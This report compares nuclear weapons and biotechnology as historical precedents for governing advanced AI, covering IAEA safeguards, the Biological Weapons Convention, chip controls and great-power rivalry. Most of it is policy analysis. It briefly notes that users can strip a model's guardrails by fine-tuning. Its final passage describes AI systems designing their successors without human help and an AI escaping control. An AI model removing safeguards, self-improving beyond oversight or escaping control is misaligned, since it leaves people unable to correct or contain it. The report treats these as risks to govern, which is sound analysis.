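# Biotechnology, rather than nuclear weapons, as the closer historical precedent for AI

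## The two precedents and why the choice between them matters

Governments and researchers who want to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have little experience of doing so, so they reason from precedent, using past cases to predict how AI will behave or which rules will work for it. The most prominent precedent is the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Policy proposals draw on the same history. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that AI might need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Others have called for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

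Others argue that AI has more in common with the life sciences, where knowledge is widespread, civilians do most of the research, and the work that leads to a vaccine can also lead towards a weapon. Nobody in this debate disputes that AI is dual-use, meaning that largely the same knowledge, equipment and people can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Nuclear technology and biology are also dual-use, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, gives both as examples. But governments have tried to separate peaceful uses from harmful ones in very different ways in the two fields.

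### How nuclear control works

No one can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), however much expertise they have. Producing either takes large industrial plants, and both materials give off measurable signatures. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that routine inspections can detect even tiny traces and so expose secret work.

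Two other features have helped. Weapons programmes have belonged to governments from the start, so the parties to any agreement are also the owners of the thing they are agreeing about. And a full-scale test is hard to hide, because seismic stations in other countries record the shock. (A test is not strictly necessary: the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tried out its design.)

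The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that the material stays in peaceful use.

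In its brochure on the system, the IAEA compares the core of the work to a bank audit. A state reports what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors visit the facility, compare its books with the state's report, and check that the material is there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. They also compare the building with the design the state submitted, in case someone has put the plant to another use. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, and dust swiped from surfaces can reveal undeclared plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

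Nuclear material accounts use a unit called the "significant quantity", which IAEA (2015) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out making an explosive device. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, as part of its safeguards for 190 states.

This is the most developed inspection system for any dangerous technology, and it still has large gaps. The discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq in 1991 showed that inspectors had concentrated on the material that states declared and were poorly equipped to find undeclared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and information. For 2024, the agency could conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in only 75 of the 190 states. For most of the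 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

Inspectors also depend on access. Before the American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent needed for a bomb. In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out diversion of the declared material (IAEA 2026). A year after the strikes, the fate of the stockpile was still uncertain because Iran was not letting inspectors into the bombed sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, an AFP report carried by Space War.

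In the five nuclear-weapon states, IAEA safeguards cover only selected facilities that those states have offered. Two of the five, the United States and China, are also the leading AI powers. An "IAEA for AI" with real powers over them would therefore have to go further than the IAEA does. A closer model would be the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's strategic nuclear forces, though Russia halted those inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year.

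### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking, by inspection, monitoring or data, whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Enforcement means acting against a party found to have broken it. Discussions of AI treaties often conflate the two, although the nuclear system separates them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. The agency reports to the United Nations Security Council, which may impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing.

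After an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's earlier secret nuclear programme in 2002, IAEA inspectors found Iran in violation of its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. That sequence failed at the last step in Syria. International inspectors found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining the treaty that bans them, but better inspections would not have helped, because Russian vetoes in the Security Council shielded the Syrian government from the consequences.

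### What people mean by the biotechnology precedent

The biological precedent is a looser one, because "biotechnology" can refer to at least three sets of rules, which bind different people.

Some writers have in mind the treaty ban on biological weapons, which binds states and concerns war and national security. It is the natural comparison for an agreement between the United States and China on dangerous AI.

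Others mean the oversight of laboratory research, which applies to individual scientists and their institutions. Committees review risky experiments before they start, funders attach conditions to their grants, and some journals consider whether a paper would do harm before they publish it. Scientists devised some of these safeguards themselves, most famously at the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The counterpart in AI would be rules on which experiments a company may run and what it may publish.

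Regulators also license commercial products. In the United States, a drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Afina and Lewis, who reject the nuclear model, suggest a similar approach for AI, with release in stages and audits and risk assessments along the way. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also lists the FDA among its preferred models, along with the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications.

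A person can accept one of these comparisons and reject another. Licensing works on companies that want to sell openly and need permission to do so, but not on a military laboratory that never intends to sell anything. A disarmament treaty would do little to ensure that a medical chatbot gives sound advice. Saying that AI resembles biotechnology therefore doesn't settle any policy question until the speaker specifies which rules they mean.

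### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which also covers toxins, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It supplemented the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of such weapons in war. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN disarmament office's overview, lists 189 member states and describes the treaty as the first to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the NPT, the BWC makes no exception for states that already had the weapons. Members had nine months from its entry into force to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful purposes.

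Under Article I, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ..." (prophylactic means preventing disease). The ban also covers weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

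Under this wording, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, legality depends on the purpose and quantity of what a state holds, not on a fixed list of forbidden items. The BWC permits staff at a vaccine plant to grow a dangerous microbe to produce a vaccine against it. The state breaks the treaty if they grow the same microbe to fill weapons, or in amounts that no vaccine programme could explain, even if the building and equipment are identical.

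The criterion is well suited to a fast-moving field. A list of agents drawn up in 1972 would have gone out of date when genetic engineering arrived, whereas Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". The drawback is that an inspector would have to judge an activity's purpose, which no instrument can measure, although quantities and the type of equipment may give some indication of it. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, can weigh uranium and compare the result with a ledger.

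The BWC has no inspectors. Members agree to consult one another about problems, and any member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, which can open an investigation. The treaty's three depositaries (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, now Russia) each hold a veto there. Since 1987 members have also had confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities that nobody inspects. Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in the unit that supports the treaty; the IAEA's safeguards department employs almost 850 people. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of the BWC until the Soviet state dissolved.

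### What the choice changes for AI

The rest of this report uses three terms from the AI debate. Compute means the specialised chips that developers need to train and run AI models, and the calculation those chips perform. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. An open-weight model is one whose learned parameters (its weights) anyone can download, copy and run.

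Suppose the United States, China and several dozen other states agree that nobody will train a model beyond a certain level of capability until independent testers have judged it safe. How should they make sure that everyone keeps to the agreement?

A negotiator who starts from the nuclear precedent looks for something to count, and in AI that is compute. AI Frontiers, although sceptical of the whole approach, describes a concentrated supply chain in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. An inspectorate could register chips as they leave the factory, visit data centres to check that the chips are where their owners say, and treat any large unregistered cluster as a warning. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way. The inspectorate would also need a threshold equivalent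 to the significant quantity for nuclear material, which is harder to set for chips because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware.

A negotiator who starts from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) expects that counting chips or staff won't reveal violations, because both can serve permitted and forbidden work. The agreement would forbid a purpose or a kind of system and leave each state to write the ban into national law. Laboratories would adopt rules for hazardous experiments, and governments would exchange yearly declarations. The parties would accept that some cheating will go undetected and rely on stigma, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services to keep it rare.

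Following either precedent carries a risk. If dangerous models need little compute, or if their weights are already circulating, an inspectorate that counts chips would find no violations while the danger grew elsewhere. If such models continue to need enormous clusters, a treaty modeled on the BWC would leave uninspected the one thing outsiders could have checked. Wasil and colleagues draw the second lesson from their cases and think any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification.

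The better precedent may also depend on the kind of AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) suggests that a regime like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, while governance like that developed for genetic engineering might suit AI that is risky but easily accessible. On this view, a frontier model in a guarded data centre and an open-weight model on a private computer could call for different precedents, even if the second is only a later copy of the first.

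There are three positions on these questions. The first is that the life sciences are the closer precedent. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) argues this mainly on the grounds of access, since uranium and plutonium are rare and closely monitored, while private companies and even individual researchers can develop language models. The second position defends the nuclear precedent, citing the scale of the possible harm, the rivalry between great powers, and the physical bottleneck created by advanced chips. The third distrusts both comparisons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework* favors building on existing regulators and standards bodies, and *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* finds the differences between biological and AI risk more compelling than the similarities. Hatz takes a milder view, arguing that a precedent can supply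 concepts and warnings even where its institutions would not transfer.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The camps differ on whether dangerous capability will continue to require scarce compute, and on how quickly it spreads once somebody has achieved it. In biology, tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person, has slowed that spread, but it is unclear whether anything similar slows it in AI. The camps also disagree about whether a state could hide a large AI programme as the Soviet Union hid its biological one, and whether the civilians who lead the field would hold back without being forced to. Finally, they disagree about how much the Biological Weapons Convention restrained its members, given that nobody was checking their compliance.

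## The case that AI resembles the life sciences more than the bomb

Nuclear control works by restricting access to a rare material. Supporters of the biological precedent doubt that anything in AI will stay rare for long. They say AI resembles the life sciences in four ways: knowledge of the field is widespread, the same research serves good and harmful ends, outsiders can rarely verify that others are following the rules, and civilians do most of the work.

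Two of these claims depend on the technology, regardless of who governs it: that knowledge is enough to build something dangerous, and that the same research can lead to a cure or a weapon. Civilian leadership depends on politics and money, and a government could end it by taking over the laboratories. Verification depends on both the technology, which limits what inspectors could see, and governments, which decide whether to let them in.

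### Danger, cost and secrecy

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan made an early structured comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for the head of IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. According to Hatz, the goals they stressed included preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and reducing catastrophic risk.

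Allen and Chan profiled technologies on five dimensions: destructive potential, cost, complexity, the overlap between military and civilian uses, and the difficulty of spying on or monitoring the work. These help explain why the bomb has been easier to contain than its destructiveness would suggest. A nuclear weapon is expensive and hard to make, and the plants that produce its material are hard to hide. Military aircraft are also expensive, and other states can count them. Cyber weapons are at the other extreme, since a small team can write one and there is nothing to photograph. Biology is closer to cyber weapons than to the bomb, because industry uses much of the same equipment and a harmful project can look like a harmless one.

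Allen and Chan thought AI might be a worst case, and they rated its destructive potential as high. Advancing the field takes scarce talent and a great deal of money, but applying existing work may take little of either. Armed forces and companies compete for the same people and use much the same hardware, which makes hostile work hard to tell from commercial work. AI might therefore be nearly as dangerous as the bomb while lacking the features that made the bomb controllable.

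That only partly supports the biological precedent. On this account, AI resembles biotechnology because it is potentially cheap, dual-use and hard to monitor, but the harm it might do invites comparison with the bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, which may be catastrophic and irreversible, but identifies how quickly and cheaply AI spreads as the key difference.

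The low costs that worried Allen and Chan apply mainly to using or adapting a model that somebody else has paid to train. Few organisations have enough advanced chips to train a leading model themselves. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think AI and nuclear weapons differ more than they resemble each other, but they concede that both depend on finite physical inputs, with chips playing the role for AI that fissile material plays for a bomb.

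### Widespread knowledge

Nuclear physics was not secret at first. After scientists discovered fission in 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to withhold their results, and some journals went along. But *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed the *Physical Review* was publishing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation of the bomb's potential and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously. From June 1942 the Manhattan Project controlled people and materials as well as information, but Soviet spies still undermined its security, according to work by Toby Ord that Hatz reviews.

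Secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for why so few countries have nuclear weapons. A country that knew in outline how to build a bomb still needed fissile material, which other countries could deny it. The resemblance between AI and biology is clearer in how far knowledge will take someone than in how many people have it. The life sciences have no single material equivalent to enriched uranium, and many countries have skilled people and well-equipped laboratories. The main obstacle is acquiring tacit knowledge, which takes years but which inspectors cannot lock away.

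A finished AI model is even easier to pass on. Klyman and Piliero argue that helping another country with a nuclear programme requires moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border, which intelligence agencies are likely to notice. An open-weight model only has to be downloaded. Its developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can cheaply remove such guardrails by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data they choose. Klyman and Piliero add that many models only one generation behind the best are free to download.

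AI can spread even more easily than biological techniques. A copied model works as well as the original on suitable hardware, whereas someone who reads a laboratory's published methods still has to learn to carry them out. The comparison with biology may therefore make AI look easier to contain than it is, at least once a model is in circulation.

The comparison with biotechnology may make the training of new AI models look harder to contain than it is. Klyman and Piliero say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and they accept that restrictions on technology can limit who builds the most advanced models. No two governments have comparable control over the resources needed to do biology. The claim that knowledge is widespread therefore describes copying and adapting existing models much better than it describes training new ones.

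### Dual-use research

Klyman and Piliero see a sharp distinction between civilian and military nuclear programmes. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States has based its nuclear trade on this distinction, through arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. There is no comparable distinction between peaceful and harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist find a poison, and one that drafts business emails can draft disinformation just as quickly.

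This contrast overstates how easily military nuclear technology can be told apart from civilian nuclear technology. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, studies 24 weapons technologies to see how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. It classes both nuclear technology and biotechnology as hard to distinguish from their peaceful counterparts. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, and a state that has accumulated enough material can switch quickly. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

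Both accounts can be right about part of the process. A state that agrees never to enrich uranium or separate plutonium accepts a clear limit that others can check, but there is no such limit when a state insists on doing either for civilian reasons, as the long dispute over Iran illustrates.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear technology stands apart because so little of the economy depends on it. Their second dimension, integration, is how widely the armed forces and civilian industry use a technology. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, chiefly deterrence and electricity, and states keep it physically separate from most other activities. Biotechnology was also a niche field until the revolution in molecular biology, which they date from 1953. Many sectors of the world economy now use biotechnology.

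AI is used in at least as many industries as biology. That breadth is a firmer basis for the dual-use argument than AI's capacity for good or harm, which nuclear reactors share. Most countries could ban uranium enrichment with little harm to their economies, but a similar ban on biology or AI would hit hospitals, farms, software companies and many others. AI Frontiers also rejects the nuclear framework largely because AI is general-purpose.

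### Weak verification

The two dimensions in Vaynman and Volpe's study each create a problem for inspectors. If military and civilian work look alike, inspectors have to see a great deal to tell them apart. If the technology is in use everywhere, inspectors who see a great deal will also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as trade secrets or the weak points of other weapons. Governments can usually tolerate one of these problems. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both the "dead zone" and find that governments facing it tend to reject most forms of arms control.

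Nuclear technology has only the first problem. Inspectors need intrusive access to a nuclear plant, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from nuclear companies. They raised no fears about military secrets beyond the nuclear programme, and they recognised that inspections would help convince Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

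Modern biotechnology has both problems, as do cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. Biology is the only one of the five for which Vaynman and Volpe record an arms control agreement, the BWC, which has no verification system. They say their results imply "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control AI, but they infer this from the pattern across the 24 technologies they tested, which did not include AI.

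Chemical weapons are an exception to this pattern. Vaynman and Volpe score chemistry the same as modern biology, as hard to distinguish, rare in armies and common in industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, which governments agreed on even though chemical companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. If two technologies with the same profile have such different treaties, the technology cannot fully explain why the BWC has no inspectors. Governments partly chose weak verification, so AI would not necessarily share it even if AI resembles biology.

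A technology's profile can also change. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because military missiles and civilian space rockets looked alike and used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s, the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached agreements limiting their missiles. By contrast, as satellites became more versatile and more widely used, talks on banning anti-satellite weapons repeatedly failed.

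*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and reaches a more mixed answer. It compares missiles in fixed silos, which are large and easy to identify, with the biotechnology industry's fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The compute for frontier models falls somewhere between the two. A training cluster contains thousands of advanced chips, draws a lot of power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have something to look for.

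The computing cluster used for an AI training run may also serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a single run stayed within an agreed limit could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a company organises its most valuable industrial process. The owner might therefore have good reasons to keep inspectors out, even if they knew exactly which building to visit. In this respect, inspecting AI resembles inspecting biological facilities.

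Afina and Lewis argue more strongly against nuclear-style inspection. They say AI is essentially software, which is intangible and therefore difficult, if not impossible, to contain, especially as more of it becomes open source. They accept that training can require heavy investment and powerful supercomputers, but they give more weight to the many places where people then use the resulting models. Their argument is convincing for models already on private computers, but much weaker against checks on the data centres where companies train new ones.

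### Civilian dominance

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have owned every one since. Universities, hospitals and companies do most life-science research, even when public money pays for it. AI is even further from the nuclear pattern. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

This affects who has to agree to any rules and who has an incentive to get around them. Two governments that own all the weapons can negotiate limits and carry them out, but a government that wants to restrict AI has to constrain companies that hold the chips, employ the experts and have investors to satisfy. Klyman and Piliero give the example of the chip designer Nvidia, which they say repeatedly circumvented American export controls on semiconductors.

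One proposal for governing private AI laboratories borrows from space law. The Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to supervise them. A similar rule for AI would let states remain the parties to an agreement even though private laboratories do the work.

Civilian leadership is the easiest of the four resemblances to reverse. Fission research began as open academic science, and Issues in Science and Technology describes how the Manhattan Project brought a patchwork of Allied study groups under central control in 1942, only a few years after fission was discovered. A government that came to see AI as decisive for its security could try something similar. It would have to take over a much larger industry with far more customers, but the technology itself would not prevent it.

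Militaries can also make use of a field led by civilians. Several states ran biological weapons programmes that drew on the same science most biologists were using for medicine and agriculture. If AI resembles biology in this way, it may contain military projects even if it looks civilian, and the larger amount of civilian work could make them harder to spot.

### Which biological rules to borrow

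Supporters of the biotechnology precedent draw different lessons from it. Afina and Lewis focus mainly on how products and research are regulated. Besides the drug-approval model, they suggest studying the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and feed, and attempts to regulate human gene editing and embryo research in countries with very different cultures. At the international level, they would start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence and has no inspectors.

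Afina and Lewis's reasoning is partly political. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, and the fear of nuclear war helped create the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and they worried that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. On this view, an inspectorate with strong powers depends on a shared fear of the technology, which AI did not yet inspire. That argument would weaken if governments became more afraid of AI, even if the technology stayed the same.

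Klyman and Piliero propose that governments regulate how a technology is used when they cannot prevent others from possessing it. They point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use cyber operations to steal intellectual property, and to the Cold War agreement that restrained American and Soviet warships when they met at sea. Neither required a country to give up a capability. For AI, they propose a joint American and Chinese statement limiting its use in influence operations.

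They take from biology the idea that companies should assess the risks of an advanced system in a secure facility before releasing it. The standard would resemble the one for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. They also think the Biological Weapons Convention may offer a feasible model for international control, even though it has no agency for inspection or enforcement. But they would add only tiers for laboratories of concern and separate agencies for authorising laboratories and shutting them down. These tools would help a government supervise its own scientists, but would do nothing about a government that was itself breaking the rules.

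Javorsky makes the most enthusiastic case for the treaty in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, a 2023 article for the technology site Gizmodo. She is a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing more powerful AI. She objects to the nuclear precedent mainly because she thinks it shows what happens when safety comes second, and her objection has little to do with inspectors or uranium. The public learned of the bomb first and later saw the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. As a result, she argues, few countries are now willing to use an energy source that she describes as more than 600 times safer than oil.

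Biotechnology, in her account, avoided that fate because prohibitions, regulations, ethics and professional norms limited how fast it moved. The BWC comes first among these. Rival superpowers agreed during the Cold War that biological weapons were in nobody's interest, and the resulting pause in the arms race let research develop responsibly. She cites the rapid development of mRNA vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that innovation can be fast under strict rules.

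Her article presents the treaty as a success and does not mention the Soviet programme. The omission is serious because the Soviet Union, one of the superpowers whose agreement she praises, secretly broke the treaty. Governments that complied did pause, but the treaty may even have provided cover for those that didn't, since their rivals had stopped and nobody had the right to inspect. Allen and Chan, whose scorecard covers the same history, rate the handling of biotechnology's catastrophic risks as only a partial success because of the Soviet violation.

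Enemies agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, which is encouraging. But one of them cheated on a vast scale after signing the treaty and while helping to look after it, which is alarming. For an agreement on AI between the United States and China, the cheating is at least as relevant as the ban.

Javorsky's argument also combines two sets of rules that worked in different ways. Drug regulators can refuse to let vaccine developers sell their products, and the developers' success is little evidence of whether a treaty without inspectors restrains armies. This objection does not weaken her point about public backlash. A young industry may well benefit from rules that prevent an early disaster, and that would be true even if every party to the BWC had cheated.

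### The Human Genome Project as a model

*A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Coral, 2024) proposes the Human Genome Project, the 13-year international effort to map human DNA that began in 1990, as a model for AI. Coral writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the comparison with nuclear weapons has encouraged governments to stockpile resources in pursuit of national supremacy, and she would rather they build something together.

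She would copy three features of the project. American agencies led it and Congress provided $3.8 billion, but universities in Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China shared the sequencing. Participants agreed, in what she calls the Bermuda Accord, to put DNA sequence data into public databases within 24 hours of producing it. The project set aside up to five percent of its budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. An AI equivalent would bring together universities, national laboratories and companies to develop an open, public language model for civic institutions to use.

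Coral concedes that the match is imperfect. Unlike the genome project, AI development has no clear end point, and governments would be starting late because much of the technology is already in circulation. Two larger difficulties remain. Governments funded and led the genome project from the beginning, whereas private companies lead AI, so the project fits badly with one of the main reasons for preferring biology to the bomb as a precedent. The project also treated rapid publication as a virtue. That was sensible for a map of human DNA, but a developer who followed the same rule with a dangerous AI model would give up control of it within a day.

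## The case that nuclear weapons remain the closer precedent

Defenders of the nuclear precedent want governments to concentrate on the training of dangerous AI models, before anyone can release them. Training requires scarce chips, which governments could control much as they control fissile material. Defenders also see a political similarity to nuclear weapons, because a lead in AI might let one great power dominate the others, a prospect that biological weapons never offered.

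*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues both that AI could upset the balance of power as the bomb did and that governments can control it by controlling chips. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Either argument could hold without the other. If chips became plentiful, AI could still upset the balance of power, but governments would have lost their easiest means of controlling it.

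### Compute as fissile material

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the steps in processing uranium with the steps in building an AI model. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into reactor fuel or, if it continues, bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training uses the chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor them.

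Sastry and colleagues liken the chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and the data centre to an enrichment plant. Data, which chips process during training, corresponds more closely to uranium than the chips do. This only slightly weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, because nuclear controls cover centrifuges too. A state's enrichment capacity largely determines its "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. An AI inspectorate could similarly estimate how long a country's chips would take to train a model above an agreed limit.

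The supply of compute is in one respect more concentrated than that of nuclear technology. Through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting states coordinate controls on dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. That concentration may not last, because export controls give targeted countries a reason to build their own supply chain.

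Chips are harder than uranium to detect in transit because they are not radioactive. Border guards cannot find them with radiation monitors, and many of the IAEA's methods rely on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium. A large data centre is easier to detect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus powered by a nuclear plant, and considers the data centre as detectable as the plant.

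Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", propose making up for chips' lack of detectable radiation by building controls into them. A chip could determine which country it is in by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if it is in the wrong one. It could also require a new cryptographic licence at regular intervals. Neither control is possible with uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it, and would keep export controls as the main barrier.

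The comparison is weaker for substitutes. A bomb-maker can choose between uranium and plutonium, but governments watch both, whereas a developer who cannot get the best chips can use more of the older or weaker ones, at a higher cost. Sastry and colleagues would apply controls only to specialised AI chips, to spare ordinary computer users, and they accept that many capabilities, including risky ones, will eventually be achievable without those chips.

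The most troublesome substitute for compute is a finished model. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a person with moderate expertise who obtains the weights can skip the most demanding step, which nobody can do with stolen bomb designs. Supporters of the biological precedent can fairly claim this as support for their view. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to conceding it when they explain the danger of leaked weights by comparing them to a published "cookbook" for biological weapons, which nobody could recall.

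Chips, like biological equipment, are reusable. An inspector who finds plutonium missing knows that something is wrong, but a cluster used to train a forbidden model last month will still have all its chips. Counting the chips only sets an upper limit on what the owner could have done.

However, plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades, while an AI chip falls well behind newer models within a few years, so a country cut off from new chips steadily loses ground. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that officials verify that old chips are scrapped, in case owners declare working ones defunct and sell them.

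The largest difference is how much of the input a dangerous project needs. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but no such minimum of compute is known for AI, and better hardware and software keep reducing the cost of reaching any given capability. Hendrycks and colleagues rest their case on the close link between compute and performance. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent on standard tests and a pattern that has held while compute grew by a factor of a million billion. This is good evidence that more compute makes a better model, but not that a particular capability will keep needing the same amount.

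Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that technical progress will erode controls on compute. They suggest that such controls may affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first, but not whether it spreads, and that society should use the delay to prepare defences. But training frontier models has been getting more expensive. They calculate that if the trends of the preceding decade continued, training a leading system in 2032 would cost about 2.2 percent of American GDP, similar to the yearly cost of the Apollo programme. An inspectorate that monitored chips could therefore keep track of the newest models while losing track of cheaper ones as capable as the leading models of a few years before.

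How much this matters depends on the danger. A model gives a state a military advantage only while it is ahead of rivals' models, but a model that can help a terrorist make a weapon remains dangerous long after better ones appear. Compute controls are therefore better suited to rivalry between great powers than to terrorism, yet Hendrycks and colleagues propose them mainly for use against terrorists and small hostile states. They admit that the controls are not a permanent solution and want governments to use the time gained to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

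The same erosion affects the timing of any treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an inspection agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but argues that governments need not commit themselves soon, because stronger export controls would preserve their leverage until they were ready. But if cheaper training gradually weakens that leverage, waiting would leave them with less of it when they negotiate.

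Chemical weapons may offer a closer match than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts both the parallels and the limits of the nuclear comparison, and cites earlier work that found a strong analogy in the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on precursors, the ingredients of these weapons. Like chips, many precursors have large legitimate markets. This analogy doesn't support the BWC as a model, because the chemical treaty has inspectors and something physical for them to count.

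Defenders of the nuclear precedent can also argue that nuclear controls have had some success. Sastry and colleagues observe that no nuclear terrorism has occurred in the nearly 80 years since the first bombs, although many countries have produced large amounts of nuclear power. They think nuclear controls deserve some of the credit, while noting that North Korea evaded them and that governments built the system mostly in response to crises. They would prefer AI controls to be in place before powerful model weights are widely available, which leaves less time than the nuclear system had to develop.

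### The prospect of decisive advantage

The strategic argument is about the technology's value to states. Biological weapons had little military value, so most governments lost little by giving them up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to be worth far more to a state than any one weapon, because it would speed up the invention of every other weapon.

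They distinguish two degrees of advantage. The lesser would let a state overpower its enemies, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure, but would leave their nuclear deterrent in place. The greater, which they call a strategic monopoly, would remove that deterrent too. For example, an AI that could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher might allow its owner to strike first without fear of retaliation.

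*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state might gain a dominant lead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A rival government would have reason to fear both success, which might leave it at the leader's mercy, and failure, since an AI that escaped control would threaten everyone.

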